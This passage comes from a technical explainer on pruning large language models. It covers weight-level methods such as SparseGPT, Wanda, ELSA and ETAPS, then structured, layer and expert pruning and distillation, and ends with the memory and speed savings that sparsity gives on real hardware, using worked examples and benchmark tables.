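SparseGPT never changes the weights in a column after passing it. In the earlier two-weight example, removing the first weight still gives an error of 0.875, as with Optimal Brain Surgeon, but removing the second gives an error of 2 because the first can no longer change. In a test on OPT-2.7B, Frantar and Alistarh found that SparseGPT's layer errors were on average only about 20% higher than those of exact least-squares solutions for the same masks.

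The algorithm chooses the mask in blocks of 128 columns as a compromise. Choosing the whole mask at the start would ignore how the adjustments change later weights, while choosing it one column at a time would require removing the same share of weights from every column, including those that multiply the very large inputs. For the 2:4 pattern, the algorithm uses blocks of four columns and removes the two lowest-scoring weights from each row of a block.

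Pruning OPT-175B this way took about four hours on one GPU. At 50% sparsity, its WikiText-2 perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than the dense model's 8.35, but its perplexity on two other text collections rose by 2% to 3%. Perplexity rose more in smaller models, going from 27.66 to 36.85 for OPT-125M.

### Wanda

Wanda leaves out both the matrix inverse and the adjustment. Its score for the weight that connects input *j* to neuron *i* is

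$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

where the norm ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input *j*'s squares over all calibration tokens. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Here is one neuron with four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Input norm | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Magnitude score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
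| Wanda score | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning removes the second and third weights, and Wanda removes the third and fourth. The second weight is the smallest of the four, but it multiplies by far the largest input. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the neuron's output is the sum of the removed weights' squared Wanda scores. That comes to 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2 for magnitude pruning and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.0 for Wanda.

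Sun and colleagues show that their score is a simplified form of SparseGPT's. SparseGPT's score, with the small constant λ written out, is

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

Set λ to zero and ignore every entry of *XX*ᵀ off the diagonal. The remaining diagonal entries are ‖*X*ⱼ‖², and the inverse of a diagonal matrix just contains their reciprocals. The score becomes

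$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_j\rVert^2}=\left(|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert\right)^2$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, and squaring positive numbers does not change their order. Le Cun and colleagues made the same simplification in Optimal Brain Damage, but for the loss of the whole network rather than the output of a single neuron, as in Wanda.

The simplification loses information about inputs that vary together. In the example, the third and fourth weights have opposite signs. If their inputs always rise and fall in proportion, the two contributions nearly cancel, and removing both weights gives a squared error of 0.04. If one input is always negative when the other is positive, the error is 1.96, but Wanda's scores are the same in both cases.

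Comparing weights only within their own row, rather than across the whole layer, gave better results in Sun and colleagues' tests on the original LLaMA 7B, even though it allows fewer masks. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.68. At 50% sparsity, switching from comparison across the layer to comparison within rows lowered perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26 with Wanda's score and from 17.29 to 13.41 with plain magnitude. The researchers found no such benefit in image classifiers.

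Wanda is also much faster. It computed the scores for LLaMA 7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, not counting the pass through the model that both need. The table gives Sun and colleagues' WikiText-2 perplexities for Llama 2.

| Method | Sparsity | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0% | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 14.89 | 6.37 | 4.98 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 6.51 | 5.63 | 3.98 |
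| Wanda | 50% | 6.42 | 5.56 | 3.98 |
| Magnitude | 2:4 | 54.59 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| SparseGPT | 2:4 | 10.17 | 8.32 | 5.40 |
| Wanda | 2:4 | 11.02 | 8.27 | 5.16 |

The two methods perform almost equally at 50% sparsity. Wanda raised perplexity by 25% for the 7B model and 28% for the 70B model, which doesn't support Frantar and Alistarh's conclusion from the OPT models that larger models are easier to prune. Accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests does support it. The 7B model's average fell from 59.7% to 56.2%, while the 70B model's stayed at about 67%.

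Comparing a pruned model with a smaller dense one is a better test for someone choosing between them. With half of its weights removed from any position, Llama 2 13B averaged 60.8% on the seven tests, about one point more than the dense 7B model. With half removed in the 2:4 pattern, it averaged 55.0%, which was lower than the dense 7B model's score.

Later refinements have brought small gains at 50% sparsity. *F-WANDA* (2026) adds gradients of the model's loss to Wanda's scores. Compared with Wanda, this raised the MMLU score of the pruned Llama 2 7B by 1.6 points but took 2.4 times as long. In the 2:4 pattern, it gives exactly the same result as Wanda.

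### Where the layer-wise goal breaks down

Adjusting the surviving weights matters more as sparsity rises. Sun and colleagues added such an adjustment to Wanda and saw no improvement at 50% sparsity. At 70%, it lowered LLaMA 7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, still five times the dense model's. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Plug-and-Play Weight Refinement for Sparse Large Language Models*, refined the weights that SparseGPT leaves. They solve for all rows together and gradually increase a penalty on the weights that the mask requires to be zero. On Llama 2 7B at 70% sparsity, this took less than two extra minutes and lowered perplexity by 15% from SparseGPT's value of about 28, but the result is still far above the dense model's.

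Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unseen Frontier* that solving the layer-wise problem better will not be enough, because it is the wrong problem. Small errors in early layers change the inputs of later ones and accumulate. Earlier layers also stay fixed while the program prunes later ones, so they cannot help correct the result. Finally, the layer-wise goal penalizes every difference from the dense model's intermediate results, even though a sparse model might predict text well with quite different ones.

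One experiment pruned OPT-125M to 90% sparsity using between 256 and about 32,000 passages of calibration text. With little text, matching the dense model's outputs layer by layer worked better than training directly on next-token prediction. As the amount of text grew, matching soon stopped improving, while direct training kept getting better. Layer-wise matching is therefore a sensible choice for a quick job with 128 passages, but a poor one when more data and computation are available.

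Long replies create a further mismatch, because the calibration text is fixed but the model's input during generation includes the tokens it has just produced, along with any mistakes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDecoding*, tracked a 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B as it generated text and found that the difference between its internal values and the dense model's grew quickly over the first dozen tokens, then levelled off. Their method keeps SparseGPT's procedure but collects *X* while the dense model generates its own answers.

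Lee and colleagues' own method, ELSA, gives up the layer-wise goal and works on the loss 𝓛 of the whole model. It keeps an ordinary copy of the weights *x*, a sparse copy *z*, and a running record *u* of the difference between them. It repeats three steps:

$$x\leftarrow\arg\min_x\;\mathcal L(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x-z+u\rVert^2,\qquad z\leftarrow\text{prune}(x+u),\qquad u\leftarrow u+x-z$$

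The first step improves the model's predictions while pulling *x* towards the sparse copy, though training carries out this step only approximately. The second removes the weights with the lowest scores, using gradient information that the optimizer already stores. The third increases the pull wherever the copies still differ. At high sparsity, λ starts at zero and rises during the run, so the model has time to adapt.

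ELSA still retrains the model, but only briefly. It trains on 32,768 passages (67 million tokens), while Xu and colleagues retrained their pruned models on 50 billion tokens. ELSA's main drawback is its memory use. For Llama 2 7B, the weights, the extra copies and the optimizer state take up 142 GB, which is more than ordinary retraining needs.

### Gradual pruning with a small correction

In October 2026 Randrianantenaina and colleagues published ETAPS, which also uses the loss of the whole model but trains only a small part of it. The weights at any stage are

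$$w=M\odot(\theta+\delta)$$

The original weights θ never change, and the correction δ is zero almost everywhere. In Llama 2 7B, δ can have up to 80 million non-zero entries, about 1.2% of the number of weights that ETAPS can prune. Most of the memory saving comes from keeping the optimizer's running averages only for these entries.

ETAPS starts with the dense model and a first set of gradients from 128 passages. For sparsity above 60%, it then goes through 32 stages:

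1. Score every surviving weight by its current magnitude times the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to it.
2. Rank these scores across the whole model and remove the lowest ones, enough to reach the stage's target. Removed weights never return.
3. Move any correction entries that belonged to removed weights to surviving weights with large gradients.
4. Train the correction on next-token prediction and collect gradients for the next round of scores.

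The sparsity targets rise steeply at first and then level off. For a final target of 90%, the first stage removes about 8% of the weights, and the model is 79% sparse by the sixteenth stage. The training periods lengthen from 8 steps after the first removal to 248 after the last, so more than three quarters of the training happens after the model has reached 79% sparsity, when each further removal does more harm.

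ETAPS ranks all weights together, so the ranking also determines how much of each part of the model is removed. In Llama 2 7B at 90% sparsity, one matrix kept 42% of its weights and another kept only 0.1%.

Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. These are the resulting WikiText-2 perplexities for Llama 2 7B:

| Version | 50% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
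| Complete method | 6.66 | 20.98 |
| All weights removed in one step, then the same training | 6.54 | 34.17 |
| Training periods of equal length | 6.68 | 23.19 |
| Scores from magnitude alone | 6.71 | 32.64 |
| No correction | 8.31 | 463.2 |

At 50% sparsity, pruning in one step works as well as pruning in many, and simple scores work nearly as well as better ones. Every part of the method matters at 90%, especially the correction. The number of stages is less critical, since four already gave 22.04. These results agree with *One Shot vs. Iterative*, which found repeated pruning worthwhile only at high sparsity.

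The next table compares the methods on Llama 2 7B, whose dense perplexity is 5.47 in this test. Sun and colleagues got 5.12 for the same model under different settings, so their figures are not comparable with these. ALPS prunes one layer at a time and solves each layer's pruning problem more accurately than SparseGPT. The last column gives the GPU time for pruning to 90% sparsity on Nvidia H200 chips.

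| Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 16.00 | 1,920 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 | under 0.01 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 77.08 | 2,226 | 6,477 | 0.01 |
| SparseGPT | 7.00 | 10.20 | 27.77 | 119.4 | 1,369 | 0.06 |
| ALPS | 6.85 | 9.28 | 18.88 | 48.20 | 232.2 | 0.92 |
| ELSA | 7.27 | 8.36 | 12.42 | 17.99 | 27.98 | 3.24 |
| ETAPS | 6.66 | 7.69 | 10.99 | 14.17 | 20.98 | 1.66 |

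ETAPS took an hour and 40 minutes on one GPU, while ELSA took 49 minutes on four. ETAPS stored 28 GB, a fifth of ELSA's total, again not counting intermediate results. It does not greatly reduce the computation in each training step, since it still computes gradients for all the weights.

The table overstates the benefit of choosing weights gradually, because ELSA and ETAPS trained on 256 times as much text as the other methods used for calibration. For a fairer comparison, Randrianantenaina and colleagues also pruned the model to 90% with Wanda and then retrained all surviving weights on the same amount of text as ETAPS. Retraining took 5.12 GPU-hours and lowered perplexity from 6,477 to 31.27, so most of the improvement over one-shot pruning comes from the training itself. ETAPS lowers perplexity by another third in a third of the GPU time. These results come from single runs, so small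 differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Is a 90% sparse model usable?

Lee and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that ELSA reaches almost 90% sparsity "without significant performance degradation". ELSA's perplexity on the C4 text collection was 7.8 times lower than that of the best earlier method, but the earlier method's model was useless. On WikiText-2, ELSA's perplexity was 26.97, against 5.47 for the dense model. ETAPS improves on that but still has nearly four times the dense model's perplexity.

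The 90% sparse Llama 2 7B from ETAPS did little better than guessing on seven multiple-choice tests. It averaged 38.8%, compared with 60.2% for the dense model and about 36% for random guessing. It scored clearly above the guessing level on only two tests, one on easy science questions and one on choosing the likely continuation of a text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models from Wanda, SparseGPT, ELSA and ETAPS all scored exactly 52.71%, which suggests that each model gave the same answer to every question.

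Larger models keep more of their ability at 90% sparsity, but a smaller dense model is still the better choice. After ETAPS prunes Llama 2 70B to 90% sparsity, it has about 6.8 billion weights left, roughly as many as the dense 7B model. Its perplexity is 11.69, more than twice the dense 7B model's 5.47. The sparse model would also take up more space because the positions of its weights have to be stored. For general use, a 90% sparse model is not a sensible choice at any size tested so far. Llama 2 7B already loses a good deal at 70% sparsity, where it averages 49.2% on the seven tests.

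The newer methods are more useful at 50% sparsity, especially in the 2:4 pattern that chips support. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B pruned to this pattern had a perplexity of 12.13 with Wanda, 10.87 with SparseGPT and 7.50 with ETAPS. MaskLLM, which trains a mask to choose which two weights to keep in each group of four, reached 7.33. The ETAPS and MaskLLM models both averaged about 54% on the seven tests, six points below the dense model.

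## What happens when whole neurons, layers or experts are removed?

Structured pruning leaves a smaller dense network that can run on any chip that could run the original, using the same kernels. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) cut the original LLaMA 7B from 6.74 to 5.42 billion weights this way. Memory use fell from 13.5 to 10.9 GB, and the time to process a test text on one GPU fell from 69 to 59 seconds.

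Removing whole neurons, layers or experts usually lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of weights individually, because a neuron has both important and unimportant weights and the method must keep or delete them together. In a model 5,120 numbers wide, a single neuron can have more than 10,000 weights. When Wanda removed half of Llama 2 7B's weights individually, perplexity rose to 1.25 times that of the dense model. In *From Local to Global*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Wanda that removes whole neurons and attention heads. At 50% removal, the model's perplexity was 6.7 times that of the dense model.

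### Width: parts that must go together

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the feed-forward part, a matrix *W*_up computes the neurons' values and a matrix *W*_down combines them into the output. Neuron 3 has its incoming weights in row 3 of *W*_up and its outgoing weights in column 3 of *W*_down, so removing it means deleting both. If a program deleted row 3 of *W*_up but column 7 of *W*_down, the matrix sizes would still match, but neurons 4 to 7 would each be multiplied by another neuron's outgoing weights. The weights of an attention head must also be removed together. Yu, An and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, remove a head by deleting its three input matrices and the matching columns of the attention part's output matrix.

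LLM-Pruner finds these groups automatically. It starts from any neuron and adds every neuron that receives input only from it or sends output only to it. It repeats this for each neuron it adds, until the group stops growing. It then scores each group *G* by

$$I_G=\sum_{w\in G}\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w}\right|$$

This is the slope term of the Taylor expansion, which Le Cun and colleagues dropped because the slopes are zero at the end of training. Ma and colleagues argue that the slopes are not zero on text from outside the training data, so the term is informative, and it takes much less computation than curvature. They computed it from ten passages of 128 tokens.

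The table shows the results of removing about 20% of LLaMA 7B's weights in several ways. The accuracy column gives the average score on seven multiple-choice tests, where guessing would average about 36%.

| What the method removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dense model) | 12.6 | 63.3% |
| Coupled groups with the lowest scores | 19.1 | 56.7% |
| Coupled groups at random | 27.5 | 52.7% |
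| Coupled groups with the smallest weights | 582 | 42.7% |
| Parts of each matrix separately, ignoring the coupling | 68,378 | 38.3% |

Removing coupled weights together matters far more than choosing the right groups to remove. Choosing groups by magnitude works worse here than choosing them at random, although magnitude works tolerably for individual weights in many networks. Ma and colleagues then retrained the models for three hours on one GPU with LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a small correction to each matrix. This raised the accuracy of the model pruned in coupled groups to 59.2%, but the model pruned without regard to coupling still had a perplexity above 13,000.

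Pruning can also shorten the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so removing one number deletes a row or column from matrices throughout the model, including those in the sensitive first and last layers. When Ma and colleagues removed 20% of the weights this way, perplexity rose to 74.6.

*SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the list before shortening it. Suppose two of its numbers always rise and fall together, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Deleting either would lose information that the next matrix expects. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same points become (1.41, 0), (2.83, 0) and (4.24, 0), and the second number can go at no cost. A rotation matrix *Q* satisfies *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, so

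$$Wx=(WQ^\top)(Qx)$$

and the program can build the reverse rotation into the next matrix without changing its output. The rescaling step between the parts of a layer depends only on the list's length, which rotation preserves. SliceGPT uses principal component analysis to choose rotations that concentrate the variation in as few numbers as possible, then deletes the rows and columns for the rest.

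In Yu and colleagues' tests, SliceGPT at 20% lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy from 66.7% to 54.3%, while a structured pruning method based on Optimal Brain Surgeon, which removes only heads and feed-forward neurons, lowered it only to 62.3%. Larger models lost less accuracy with both methods. Llama 2 70B fell from 73.6% to 69.6% with SliceGPT and to 70.5% with the other method.

### Depth: layers that change little

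A layer of a language model adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

If *f* is small compared with *x*, the next layer would receive almost the same input without it. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, therefore score a layer by how much it turns the direction of its input, averaged over the tokens of a calibration text:

$$BI_\ell=1-\text{average of}\;\frac{x_\ell\cdot x_{\ell+1}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

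Suppose the input is (3, 4). A layer that adds (0.3, −0.4) outputs (3.3, 3.6), which points in nearly the same direction as the input, so the layer scores 0.005. A layer that adds (4, −3) outputs (7, 1) and scores 0.29. ShortGPT computes the scores once and deletes the lowest-scoring layers.

These are mostly late layers. Men and colleagues explain that *x* grows as each layer adds to it, while the additions stay about the same size, so later ones change its direction less. The last layer is an exception. Deleting it raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on a set of books from 7.6 to 13.4, and nearly all of that increase came from losing the layer's feed-forward part.

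Llama 2 7B kept 86% of its average score on 13 tests after 9 of its 32 layers were removed. That average understates the damage, because the dense model did no better than guessing on two of the tests, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a quantized copy of the model, removing the same number of layers left MMLU unchanged but raised perplexity from 8 to 41.

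Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one block of consecutive layers. They compared the input and output of every block of the desired length and deleted the block with the smallest angle between them. A short retraining on 164 or 328 million tokens then repaired the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about half the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 or 20% in Qwen models, and then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. After retraining, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked about as well as choosing the block by angle.

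By contrast, Llama 2 70B's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers hold most of the knowledge and deep layers do more of the reasoning. Men and colleagues suspected instead that small errors build up over a long answer. MMLU accuracy stayed flat even when the pruned model had to write out its reasoning first, but this is weak evidence against the error explanation because the unpruned model scored only about 43% in that format. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even a single layer can sharply lower scores in mathematics and programming, and that the critical layers differ between model families.

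Men and colleagues concluded that language models are more redundant in depth than in width, because ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, did better than LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, which make layers narrower. That conclusion depends on which width methods they chose. When Wang and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B by 20%, ShortGPT again beat LLM-Pruner, by 55.8% to 51.0%, but the structured version of Wanda, another width method, scored 61.8%.

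### One layer's output or the whole model's loss

Like the original, the structured version of Wanda tries to preserve the output of one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues call this local pruning. Their alternative, GISP, is global: it scores every unit by its effect on the loss of the whole model. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute |*w* · ∂𝓛/∂*w*| for every weight from the calibration data, as LLM-Pruner does.
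2. Add up these values for each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, and divide by the unit's number of weights.
3. Put heads and neurons on a common scale, because the raw scores of attention parts are often ten times higher.
4. Rank all units in the model together and remove a few with the lowest scores.

GISP needs its many small rounds to beat local pruning at high sparsity. Removing 50% of Llama 2 7B in a single global step gave a perplexity of 159, worse than the 81 from local pruning, while removing it over 112 rounds gave 64. A full run takes about two hours, compared with seven minutes for four local runs, but every round produces a usable model of a different size. GISP has little or no advantage when little is removed. At 20% on Llama 2 13B, its perplexity was 15.1, compared with 14.6 for local pruning.

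A global method can also prune a model for a specific task. For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with the gap between the losses on right and wrong answers, since the model only has to rank the right answer first. After GISP removed 40% of Llama 2 13B, average accuracy was 55.5% when the pruning used general web text, 61.7% when it used training questions from the tests, and 63.3% when it also used the new loss.

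The choice of calibration data mattered even more for GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct number appeared in the model's output. Qwen3-8B scored 96.7% before pruning.

| Calibration data | Share removed | Local (Wanda) | Global (GISP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 20% | 25.4% | 47.3% |
| Web text (C4) | 30% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
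| GSM8K training problems | 20% | 85.9% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K training problems | 30% | 16.4% | 79.7% |

At 20% pruning, using mathematics problems raised the local method's score by 60 points, far more than switching to a global objective did. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that local pruning cannot make good use of task data. At 30%, the objective made the larger difference. For a reasoning model based on Llama 3 8B, the objective already mattered more at 20%. Local pruning with mathematics problems scored 29% and global pruning 68%, compared with 74% for the dense model. The pruning was specific to GSM8K, so these scores don't show how well the pruned models would do other kinds of multi-step work.

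### Recovery by distillation

Developers who can afford more retraining usually make the pruned model imitate the dense one. Nvidia used this approach for its Minitron models. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how the company cut a model with 15 billion weights to 8 and 4 billion. For models of this size, it recommends narrowing the layers over removing them, followed by retraining with the distillation loss alone:

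$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

Here *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability that the dense model gives to token *v* at position *i*, and *q*ᵢ(*v*) is the pruned model's. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. This loss gives the pruned model more information per token than ordinary training does. If the text about Walden Pond continues with "blue", ordinary training treats "green" and "refrigerator" as equally wrong, while the dense model's probabilities show that "green" was nearly as good. When pruning removes many layers, the recipe also trains the pruned model to match some of the dense model's intermediate results.

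The 8-billion-weight Minitron needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model of the same size. Each token takes more computation, because the 15-billion-weight model has to process it too. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the extra pass raises the computation per token by a factor of about 1.6. Overall, Minitron still needed roughly 25 times less computation, not counting the training of the large model.

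*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how a company that wants models in several sizes can train only the largest from scratch and make each smaller one by pruning and distillation. The paper also cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion weights in two ways, by width and by depth, and the narrower model was more accurate overall than the shallower one. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Minitron's width method also beat its depth method, by about two points. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applied pruning and distillation to a Polish model.

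### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward parts, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$h(x)=\sum_{k\in T(x)}g_k(x)\,f_k(x)$$

where *T*(*x*) is the set of chosen experts, *f*ₖ(*x*) is an expert's output and *g*ₖ(*x*) is the weight, or gate, that the router gives it. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights are active at a time. But the next token may need any of the others, so all of them have to stay in memory. Removing half the experts nearly halves the memory. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic per token, because the router still picks eight.

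Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, working mainly at the chip maker Cerebras, score expert *j* by the average size of its contribution to the calibration tokens that use it:

$$\text{score}_j=\text{average of}\;\, g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert\;\,\text{over all tokens } x \text{ with } j\in T(x)$$

REAP scores each expert by its average contribution to the tokens it processes, which protects specialists that contribute a lot to a few tokens. An expert that contributes 0.1 to each of 1,000 tokens has a larger total contribution than one that contributes 2 to each of ten, but REAP removes the first and keeps the second. It deletes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer without retraining.

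The main alternative to deleting experts is to merge similar ones by averaging their weights. Many merging methods then give the merged expert the sum of the old gates. Lasby and colleagues show that the router can then no longer vary the mix of the original experts from token to token. Suppose one token uses experts A and B with gates 0.4 and 0.1, and another uses them with gates 0.1 and 0.4. After an equal merger, both tokens get 0.25 of each expert. After pruning, the router still controls each surviving expert separately, and errors arise only for tokens that would have used a deleted one. This doesn't prove that pruning is always better, since losing an expert completely can do more harm than averaging two.

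Lasby and colleagues tested models with 21 billion to 1 trillion weights. The table shows two of these models and includes HC-SMoE, a merging method, for the smaller one. The larger, Kimi-K2, has about 1 trillion weights and 384 experts per layer.

| Model and test | Full model | REAP, 25% of experts removed | REAP, 50% | HC-SMoE, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, programming | 55.8% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 36.4% |
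| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 88.7% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 72.1% | 66.5% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Kimi-K2, programming | 63.1% | 64.0% | 62.4% | – |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0% | 77.3% | 64.3% | – |
| Kimi-K2, tool use over several turns | 35.5% | 26.3% | 16.4% | – |

Removing half the experts with REAP produces a specialist model rather than a smaller version of the original. REAP's "near-lossless" results at 50% are for programming. Both models lost heavily on multiple-choice questions, and Kimi-K2 lost more than half its score for using tools over several turns. Even the programming scores depended on calibrating with programming examples. With general web text, they collapsed, in several cases to zero. *KEEP* (2026) also notes that calibration data strongly affects which experts a method keeps.

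REAP scores each expert alone, although experts work in groups. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, add a term for each pair. Their method, HOPE, looks for the set *P* of experts with the lowest joint cost:

$$\text{cost}(P)=\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in P}F_{ij}$$

*F*ᵢⱼ is the average product of the two experts' contributions over tokens that use both. Suppose removing expert A or B alone does 1 unit of damage, and removing C alone does 1.2. A method that scores experts separately and must remove two would choose A and B. If *F* for that pair is 0.4, removing both does 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.8 units of damage, whereas removing A and C does 2.2 if no token uses them together. Optimal Brain Damage ignored the same kind of off-diagonal term for weights. On three models with up to 122 billion weights, HOPE was the best of five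 methods in 39% of the tests and REAP in 15%. With half the experts removed, HOPE beat REAP in every test on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks, by up to 6.1 points.

A newer merging method, REAM, keeps the experts that REAP scores highest and averages the others into them, but leaves each surviving expert its own gate instead of summing the gates. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compared it with REAP on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, with 2,000 test cases each in up to 35 languages. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. With a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, REAP kept 94% of the model's score on the two writing tasks and REAM kept 63%. Summed gates therefore can't be the only problem with merging. The size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, because Rasymas and Kvedaras had to adapt REAM's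 code and compressed each model only once, and REAM's developers had reported slightly better scores than REAP's with the best of ten calibration mixtures.

REAP's losses varied across these tasks. With 25% of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B wrote marketing emails as well as before, but the share of its short website descriptions that passed the company's automatic check fell from 93.5% to 80.5%.

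## How much memory and time does a pruned model save?

Deleting layers or experts shrinks the model's file by their size. Zeroing individual weights saves no memory or time by itself, because ordinary files still store the zeros and ordinary kernels still multiply by them. To save both, a developer needs a file format that leaves out the zeros and a kernel that computes with this format faster than the standard kernel does with the full matrix.

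### The cost of recording positions

A file that leaves out the zeros has to record where the remaining weights belong. It can do this by storing the mask, with one bit for each position. In the unstructured version of the 4-by-4 matrix, the top row is 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0.4, so the file stores the mask 1011 and the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. To find the weight in the fourth position, the kernel counts two ones before it and takes the third stored value, 0.4.

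If each weight has *b* bits and a share *s* of the weights is zero, this format needs

$$b\,(1-s)+1\;\text{ bits per position}$$

At 50% sparsity with 16-bit weights, storing the remaining weights plus one bit per position to mark which were kept takes an average of 8 + 1 = 9 bits per position, or 56% of the original 16. Storing a position number beside each remaining weight instead takes much more space. The table gives the bits per position at 50% sparsity.

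| Format | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with the zeros stored | 16 | 4 |
| Mask | 9 | 3 |
| 2:4 pattern, 2-bit position per remaining weight | 9 | 3 |
| 16-bit position per remaining weight | 16 | 10 |
| 32-bit position per remaining weight | 24 | 18 |

At 50% sparsity, if the zeros follow no pattern, no format can record their positions in much less space than the mask. Each weight is equally likely to be zero or nonzero, and recording which it is takes one bit.

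The mask also stays the same size when the weights are stored in fewer bits, so pruning saves proportionally less memory in a quantized model. Removing half the weights of a 4-bit model would leave an average of 2 bits per position, but the mask raises that to 3. *Compressed sparse tiles for memory-efficient unstructured and semi-structured sparsity*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes this overhead as an obstacle to combining pruning with quantization. A developer could instead keep every weight and store it in 3 bits, so pruning the 4-bit model is only worthwhile if it does less damage than that.

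### A ceiling on generation speed

Generating a reply for one user is memory-bound, so shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 9 can make it at most 16/9 (about 1.8) times as fast. For the 8-billion-weight model on a TPU v5e, the shortest possible time per token falls from 19.5 to 11.0 milliseconds. Quantizing to 4 bits alone can make generation up to 4 times as fast, and pruning half the weights of the 4-bit model can speed it up by a further factor of up to 4/3.

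The maximum speedup is lower when the chip also has to read a large key-value cache, which pruning does not shrink. For Llama 2 13B on a text of 8,192 tokens, removing half the weights and storing a mask cuts the data read per token from 32.7 to 21.3 GB, so generation can be at most 1.5 times as fast.

Processing a prompt is different because the chip reads the weights once for many tokens. Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe both cases with one formula. For a matrix with *M* rows and *N* tokens processed together, the number of operations per byte read is

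$$I=\frac{MN}{M/C+N}$$

where *C* is the dense matrix's size divided by the compressed matrix's size. The achievable speed is *I* times the memory bandwidth, up to the chip's peak arithmetic speed. The TPU v5e reaches its peak at about 240 operations per byte. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, the formula gives:

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte, dense | Operations per byte, 50% sparse with mask | Largest speed-up |
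|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 64 | 112 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 195 | 341 (the chip manages 240) | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 910 (240) | 1,489 (240) | none |

The last column assumes that the kernel puts the zeros back once the weights are on the chip and then multiplies the full matrix, as several recent kernels do. This reduces the time spent reading weights but not the amount of arithmetic, so it cannot speed up the processing of a long prompt.

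### What 2:4 hardware speeds up

Pruning speeds up prompt processing only if the chip skips the multiplications by zero. GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. In Nvidia's A100 and later data-centre chips, tensor cores have a mode that skips the zeros in the 2:4 pattern.

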